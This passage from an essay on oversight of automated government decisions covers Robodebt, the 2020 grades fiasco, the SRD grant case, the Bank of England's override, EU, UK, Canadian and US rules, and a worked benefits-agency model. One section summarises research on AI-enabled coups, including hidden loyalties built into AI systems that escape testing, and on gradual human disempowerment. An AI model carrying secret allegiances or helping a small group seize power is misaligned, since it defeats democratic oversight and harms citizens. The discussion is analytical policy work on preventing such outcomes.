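In January 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) held that several of the rules were unconstitutional. The judge ordered the government to accept applications in person and gradually raise the grant and the income limit. The Treasury had argued that the bank check was the most reliable way to reserve a limited budget for the poorest. On appeal, the government warned that compliance could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury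 on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). A plan for permanent income support is on hold until the court rules.

### What made correction fast or slow

England's pupils all got their grades on the same morning, and any pupil who roughly knew the teacher's prediction could see the difference. Robodebt letters went out over several years, each implying that the recipient had made a mistake, and most recipients had no way of knowing that thousands of others had received the same letter.

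Ministers in England could also drop the program without leaving anyone ungraded, because every pupil already had a grade from a teacher. After the switch, 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, up from about a quarter in 2019, and universities had to find room for thousands of extra students. But the government did not have to give up money it was counting on, whereas Australia had included the savings from Robodebt in its budget. South Africa's Treasury faces the same obstacle as Australia, on a larger scale.

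Noticing an error is the first of the four conditions for correcting it, and was rarely the difficulty. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials or ombudsmen knew of serious problems years before the systems ended, but either couldn't stop them or didn't want to. Australia's Ombudsman was independent but relied on the departments it was investigating for documents and explanations, so it ended up clearing the scheme, which helped to keep it going.

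The families of A-level pupils probably also had more political influence than people on benefits. Five well-known cases can't show how much each of these factors mattered, and they leave out errors that agencies fixed quietly. Still, the contrast between the grades case and the others is large enough to suggest what a correction system needs when the people harmed are scattered, poor and unaware of one another.

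### The parts of a correction system

An agency can't find everyone affected by an error unless it keeps a log of each decision, with the data it used, the version of the program, the output and what staff did next. What each Robodebt claimant now receives depends on whether DHS calculated the debt by averaging and whether it later recalculated it, which only the records can show. But such a log is also a detailed file on millions of people that hackers and other agencies would want. Deleting old entries would reduce this risk, but the agency would also have to give up the right to pursue old debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering such debts.

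Random audits take staff time, and they miss rare errors. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰), so agencies still need to listen to complaints. An auditor must also compare decisions with the law rather than with the agency's own manual. Robodebt would have passed an audit that checked only whether the program did what DHS had designed it to do.

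DHS's comparison of averaged and manual debts in 2014 also shows that measuring an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. An agency could commit in advance to suspending a program if an audit finds that more than a stated share of its flags are wrong. The royal commission wanted an independent body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would at least make bad results harder to hide.

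Requiring agencies to apply rulings to everyone affected would do the most to make up for the weakness of appeals. Suppose one rule causes 2,000 of the invented agency's 3,430 wrongful flags, and a tribunal finds that rule unlawful. If the agency had to apply the ruling to everyone affected, one successful appeal would help 2,000 people, about seven times as many as all 274 successful appeals do now.

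Junior tribunals sometimes contradict one another, however, and applying a mistaken ruling to thousands of people would spread the mistake. The agency should therefore be free to appeal, but it should have to either appeal or comply within a few months. Publishing the rulings would let lawyers check that it had done so. The royal commission recommended that tribunals publish significant social security decisions and that departments bring them to the attention of senior officials. The number of rulings is a weaker excuse for not reviewing them now than it was in 2017, since a language model can quickly sort 13,000 decisions by their legal grounds.

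People also need protection while they wait for a result. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes evidence, given to an Australian inquiry, about a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment while her debt was under review. Officials had noted on her record that recovery should pause. Staff eventually explained that the computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it. The royal commission recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

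The usual objection to pausing a decision during an appeal is that people who do owe money will appeal just to gain time. Suppose a tenth of the invented agency's 1,520 overpaid claimants did this, and each drew a further £700 that the agency never recovered. The agency would lose about £106,000, while 343 people with correct claims would keep their income during their appeals. Pausing is harder to justify for first-time applicants, because it means paying people who may never have qualified. South Africa, for example, would have needed a great deal of money to pay every rejected applicant until their appeal ended.

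An expiry date helps when a system would otherwise continue without anyone having to decide whether it should. If DHS had needed new approval for Robodebt every two years, ministers would have had to ask in 2017 for evidence that the averaged debts were correct. That evidence could still have been false, and renewals can become a formality. The agency would also have to keep enough trained staff to take over if the program expired.

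Compensation repairs part of the damage, but late compensation can be expensive to deliver. Of the A$548.5 million that Australia may spend on the second Robodebt settlement, up to A$108.5 million will go on administration, legal costs and the company that funded the case. Fixed payments are cheaper to administer and spare people from proving what they suffered, but they overpay some and underpay others. Taxpayers fund the compensation in either case, so the officials responsible may hardly notice the cost.

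They would notice if the money came out of the savings they had promised. Suppose the invented agency recovers £700 from each of the 1,520 overpaid claimants it catches under setting A, or £1.06 million in all. If it had to pay more than £310 to each of the 3,430 people it investigated needlessly, it would lose money even before paying its investigators. Under setting B the break-even payment is £714, because the agency catches 1,000 overpaid claimants and flags only 980 honest ones. A fixed payment of £400 would therefore give the agency a financial reason to raise its threshold, even if nobody appealed.

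## How to divide the powers, and who controls the override

Audits, expiry dates and binding rulings only help if someone can stop or change the program, and others may want that power. ICE officials needed one edit to stop their detention software from recommending release, and whoever runs Albania's Diella could change its settings just as quietly. The override dilemma is that a law protecting a system from self-serving edits would also make its errors slower to fix.

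The trade-off depends partly on how many people have to agree. Suppose five officials share an override. Each would support an abusive use of it 20% of the time and oppose a necessary one 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Abusive override goes ahead | Necessary override fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official acting alone, with no others | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
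| Any three of the five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

With a single official, both risks are 20%. Requiring three of the five officials to agree cuts each risk to less than a third of that. But if one prime minister appointed all five and they vote as the prime minister wishes, they are in effect one person, and both risks return to 20%.

Suspending a fraud program is a different power from changing whom it looks for, and a government can make it easy to suspend the program but hard to change its purpose. Suspension can be abused too, since a minister might switch off a program that had begun to flag contracts awarded to friends. Suspension is still usually the safer power to give to many people, provided that the public can manage without the program for a while.

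### Orders that nobody refuses

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has so far required many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that followed orders exactly might have cleared the building before the vote.

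Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power:

- **Open loyalty:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
- **Hidden loyalty:** someone builds a secret allegiance into systems that appear to serve the state, and tests fail to find it.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack and persuade.

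Abuses much smaller than a coup also need cooperation. A caseworker told to cut off claimants in districts that voted for the opposition might refuse or call a journalist, but an AI agent might carry out the same instruction. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), AI officials would attract governments, if they can control them, because such officials would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. So a machine that is appealing because it has no private interests may also have no conscience that could make it disobey.

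Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, having auditors look for hidden loyalties, and having several parties share control of the most capable systems. A trained refusal would work best in blatant cases. But Yoon claimed that the constitution entitled him to declare martial law, so an AI system would have had to judge a constitutional dispute in the middle of the night. Whoever wrote its rules would have greatly influenced the outcome. A system that refuses orders it judges unlawful will also sometimes refuse when its superiors are right, which brings back the other half of the dilemma.

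No government can yet run its army or civil service without people, so how fully this danger develops depends on how far automation goes. An order that needs a thousand people gives each of them a chance to object or leak it. This check has never been dependable, since many officials have carried out cruel orders, including those who enforced South Africa's pass laws. But a government that automates government jobs should still replace it with another check.

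### An override that people can no longer use

A system can also become hard to override without anyone locking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and the courts. If AI does most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, keep order with automated police, and use software to draft and interpret laws. Elections might continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring what voters want.

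This could happen without anyone intending it. States that keep people in these jobs may fall behind rivals that don't, and politicians may come to depend on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Crime might fall and public services might improve at the same time, which would make the problem harder to notice. People could keep the legal right to withdraw the systems for decades after losing any practical means of enforcing it.

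The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. The evidence from these states is mixed. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over very long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic, though other political scientists disagree. Pensioners also complicate the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments court them because they vote. But a government that tried to take away pensioners' votes would have to deal with the workers, soldiers and judges who objected, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which those people matter less too.

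*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that most citizens could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners intend, the income will go to people who own capital, and a small group of political leaders and executives will stay in charge. This group could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and it is small enough to agree on how to prevent that. This is a good reason to think that humans would keep power, but it would do little for people who depend on state benefits. A few people would control the override, much as they would after a coup, even if nobody had staged one.

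The notes also point out that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that people tend to count on one institution to make up for the failure of another. They say that the state will redistribute money if workers lose their economic power, and that culture and democracy will protect citizens if the state stops needing them. Each answer may be right if only one institution is in trouble, but AI could weaken all of these institutions at once.

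Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but not feedback that would slow it, such as people organising in response. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is plausible, and history has many examples of people resisting new technology. But organised people need leverage. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and refusing to pay taxes works because the state needs the money. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people will find it easier to win strong legal powers over AI systems now than after they have lost that leverage.

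### How Britain can overrule its central bank

Governments have sometimes given power to a body that they wanted to be able to overrule, but not too easily. Until 1997 British chancellors set interest rates themselves, and were tempted to cut them at the wrong time (the problem of time inconsistency). The Bank of England Act 1998 gave the decision to a committee at the Bank.

In the Act, Parliament set the committee's goal of keeping prices stable and, subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy. The Treasury must define price stability at least once a year, and currently defines it as 2% inflation. A chancellor can therefore change the target, but only in a published notice. According to the Bank of England's account of the Act as passed, the chancellor appoints four of the nine members, and a Treasury official may attend and speak but not vote. The committee publishes its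 decisions and minutes.

The Treasury had held a much broader power since 1946. The Bank of England's notes on its charter explain that the Treasury could give the Bank any directions it thought necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor. Section 10 of the 1998 Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Operational responsibility*, took monetary policy out of that power. Section 19, in Part II of the Act, *Monetary Policy*, then gave the Treasury a narrower one, which works as follows:

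1. The Treasury consults the governor, who can't veto the order.
2. It must be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require the order.
3. It makes the order, which can take effect before Parliament has seen it and can adjust the rules for the committee.
4. It puts the order before Parliament.
5. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it.
6. Even with their approval, it lapses after three months.
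7. While the order is in force, the Bank's statutory objective doesn't apply, so nobody can blame the Bank for missing a target it has been told to ignore.

No government used this power in the Act's first 25 years. One department can start an override overnight in a banking crisis, but it must then win two votes to keep the override in force, and the override ends if its supporters do nothing.

One weakness of the time limit is that the 28 days don't include any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. In 2024 Parliament was prorogued for an election on 24 May, met again on 9 July, and began its summer break on 30 July. An order made on 24 May could have run for its full three months without either House approving it. Section 19 also doesn't expressly stop the Treasury from following one order with another.

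Two differences limit how far this arrangement applies to AI. A separate statistics office publishes inflation every month, so anyone can see whether the Bank is missing its target. Nobody publishes the number of wrongful flags, and an agency has to audit its decisions to find out. An interest rate is the same for everyone, whereas a benefits program decides each claim separately, so people also need a case override.

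An override for a program has to work faster than one for monetary policy. Twenty-eight days is a short time for a committee that normally meets only eight times a year, but in that time the hypothetical benefits agency would screen about 7,700 claims and, under setting A, wrongly flag about 376 people.

The Bank is also made up of people. Its economists could carry out a new instruction the next morning, and its committee members publish their votes, which shows outsiders when some of them have doubts. Nine copies of one AI model would probably agree even when wrong. Section 19 also rests on the assumption that the Bank will obey, which nobody could make about a superintelligent AI.

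Central bank independence may be the wrong thing to copy. People broadly agree that high inflation is bad, but they disagree about how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate, so elected politicians should keep more control over that decision. The form of the override would transfer better: a named holder issues a public order, which expires on a set date unless others vote to extend it.

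### What current laws assign to whom

Five sets of rules in Europe and North America give people some control over automated decisions. The broadest is the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them, ignore their output and stop them. Public bodies that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

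These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the *Official Journal of the European Union* in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory bodies. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new date for benefits systems as 2 December 2027. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

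The Act gives someone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the body that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). This right is in a chapter that the postponement didn't change (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But claimants probably can't use it until December 2027, when the rules that define "high-risk" begin to apply to benefits systems. According to an article on the site of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right also probably won't add much to the similar one in the GDPR, which courts have already interpreted.

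Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids fully automated decisions that have serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, so a claimant's protection depends on the safeguards in the authorising law.

Britain replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. These allow most fully automated decisions but require safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to look at it. The stricter rule survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, and a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

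Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to score each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. In the US, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), these include impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

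| | Goals | Human review | Power to suspend | Complaints | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (benefits systems: December 2027) | Developer states the intended purpose; the Act bans some uses | Trained staff at the public body | The public body; national market regulator | National market regulator | Developer's checks; public body's rights assessment |
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Not assigned | Depends on the authorising law | Data protection authority | Data protection authority; courts | Data protection authority |
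| UK, Articles 22A–22D and related law | Not assigned | On request, if no human was meaningfully involved | Data protection regulator | The organisation; regulator; courts | Data protection regulator |
| Canada's directive | Not assigned | Required at the top two impact levels | No separate holder; senior approval before launch at those levels | Existing appeal routes | Department's assessment; outside peer review above the lowest level |
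| US M-25-21 | Not assigned | The agency, for high-impact AI | The agency, which must stop using AI that doesn't comply | Appeal to the agency | The agency |

None of these rules specifies who should decide how many wrongful flags are acceptable, because they regulate how agencies use software and leave the goals to other legislation. But benefits legislation doesn't usually mention wrongful flags either, so the decision falls to whoever sets the threshold. The rules also give the operator a good deal of discretion, particularly in North America, where agencies largely assess their own systems.

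### Avoiding the duties by classification

Most of these protections depend on how a system is classified, so an agency can avoid them by arguing that its system belongs in a different category. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions says that a human makes every decision to refuse an advance. If those officials are meaningfully involved, only approvals are fully automated, so the new safeguards mainly protect people whose requests were approved.

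The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made a similar argument about several immigration tools. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Froude, who works at the campaigning legal organisation Democracy Forward, reports that DHS listed tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, then declared that they weren't. DHS reasoned that its staff did not rely fully on the output when making decisions.

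One of the tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border, estimates whether a moving object is a person, and alerts agents. DHS said that the AI "merely alerts" agents when something it was trained to detect is present. Froude replies that the tower also decides what to ignore. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

The department has a reasonable case. After an alert, agents still have to look at the situation and have legal grounds before they detain anyone. Border guards used cameras and ground sensors long before AI. If every tool that produced a lead were classed as high-impact, a motion detector might need the same paperwork as a program that assessed asylum claims. Froude's broader argument, that people can't disregard an AI's output once they have read it, would apply equally to a tip from a neighbour.

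But the memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, and an output can be one without being the only one. DHS's claim that staff didn't rely fully on the output therefore doesn't show that it wasn't a principal basis. A better test is to compare what happens to people the software flags with what happens to those it doesn't. After review, the invented agency investigates 4,950 of the 6,500 people flagged under setting A (76%) and none of the other 93,500. The output is clearly a principal basis for those investigations, even though a human approved every one. The same comparison for the towers would need figures on how often agents stop people in the area without an alert.

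DHS did publish its reasons, so Froude could criticise them. The larger weakness is that the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the strict rules apply to the tool. An outside body could make that decision, at least for tools the memorandum already presumes to be high-impact.

### Dividing the powers at the benefits agency

The invented benefits agency shows how a government could divide these powers more deliberately. Abiri recommends that institutions the public already recognises set the consequential rules for AI, with a public log of changes and a right to a review that can correct the rule as well as the result. The allocation below follows that advice and adds a separate power to stop the program.

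| Power | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how bad a wrongful flag is compared with a missed overpayment | Parliament, on a minister's proposal | It is a choice between people's interests, and voters can remove those who make it |
| Set the threshold | Head of the agency, within Parliament's ratio | It needs current data and may change often |
| Clear one person | Trained reviewers, then an independent tribunal | Reviewers know the case, and the tribunal doesn't answer to the agency |
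| Suspend flagging | The national auditor | The auditor gains nothing from the savings |
| Restart flagging against the auditor's advice | The minister, by public order | The auditor can be wrong too |
| Change the code | Two officials from different bodies, acting together | Neither can quietly redirect the program |

Suppose Parliament decides that a wrongful flag is a third as bad as a missed overpayment. The head of the agency then has to rule out setting A, which is better than setting B only if a wrongful flag is less than about 15% as bad as a missed overpayment. Setting B is still allowed, because it is better than no screening as long as a wrongful flag is no more than about 1.02 times as bad. Without discussing any software, Parliament has decided which of the two thresholds the agency may use.

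Parliament also tells the auditor to suspend flagging if more than half of the flags that reviewers uphold are wrongful. Under setting B, that share should be about 42% if, as before, reviewers reverse 30% of wrongful flags and 5% of correct ones. Then a change in employers' payroll records causes the program to make more wrongful flags. The auditor checks 300 upheld flags and finds that 60% are wrongful. The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true share is very likely above half, and the auditor suspends flagging.

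Payments continue during a suspension because the agency runs them on a separate program. At setting B's normal rate, a 28-day suspension lets through about 73 overpayments, which at £700 each cost about £51,000. That loss is small enough for one independent official to safely hold the power to stop the program. If stopping the program also stopped payments, the auditor would hardly dare to do it.

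If the minister thinks the auditor has made a mistake, the minister can restart the flags with an order modelled on section 19. The order must give reasons and lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. To avoid the Bank of England's problem, the 28 days include holidays and elections, and the minister can't issue a second order on the same grounds. The tribunal's rulings bind the agency in every similar case unless the agency appeals. The agency also keeps enough trained caseworkers to check claims by hand, so that it can manage without the program and so that someone is there to refuse an improper order.

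The arrangement could still fail if the agency gave some of its flags another name. Suppose its managers go back to setting A but investigate only the 1,000 claims with the strongest evidence, of which 200 turn out to be correct. The other 3,950 people whose flags reviewers upheld get a letter asking them to "confirm your details" by a deadline, and payments stop for anyone who misses it. The managers may think a letter is kinder than an investigation. The auditor, who counts only investigations, finds that 20% are wrongful, the agency's best result ever. But 3,230 of the letters went to people with correct claims, and if a fifth of those people miss the deadline, 646 lose their payments without appearing in the audit.

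Parliament could close this gap by defining a flag as any output that can lead to someone losing money, and by having the auditor decide which outputs count. The agency would then have to submit even routine reminders to audit whenever a missed reply could stop a payment.
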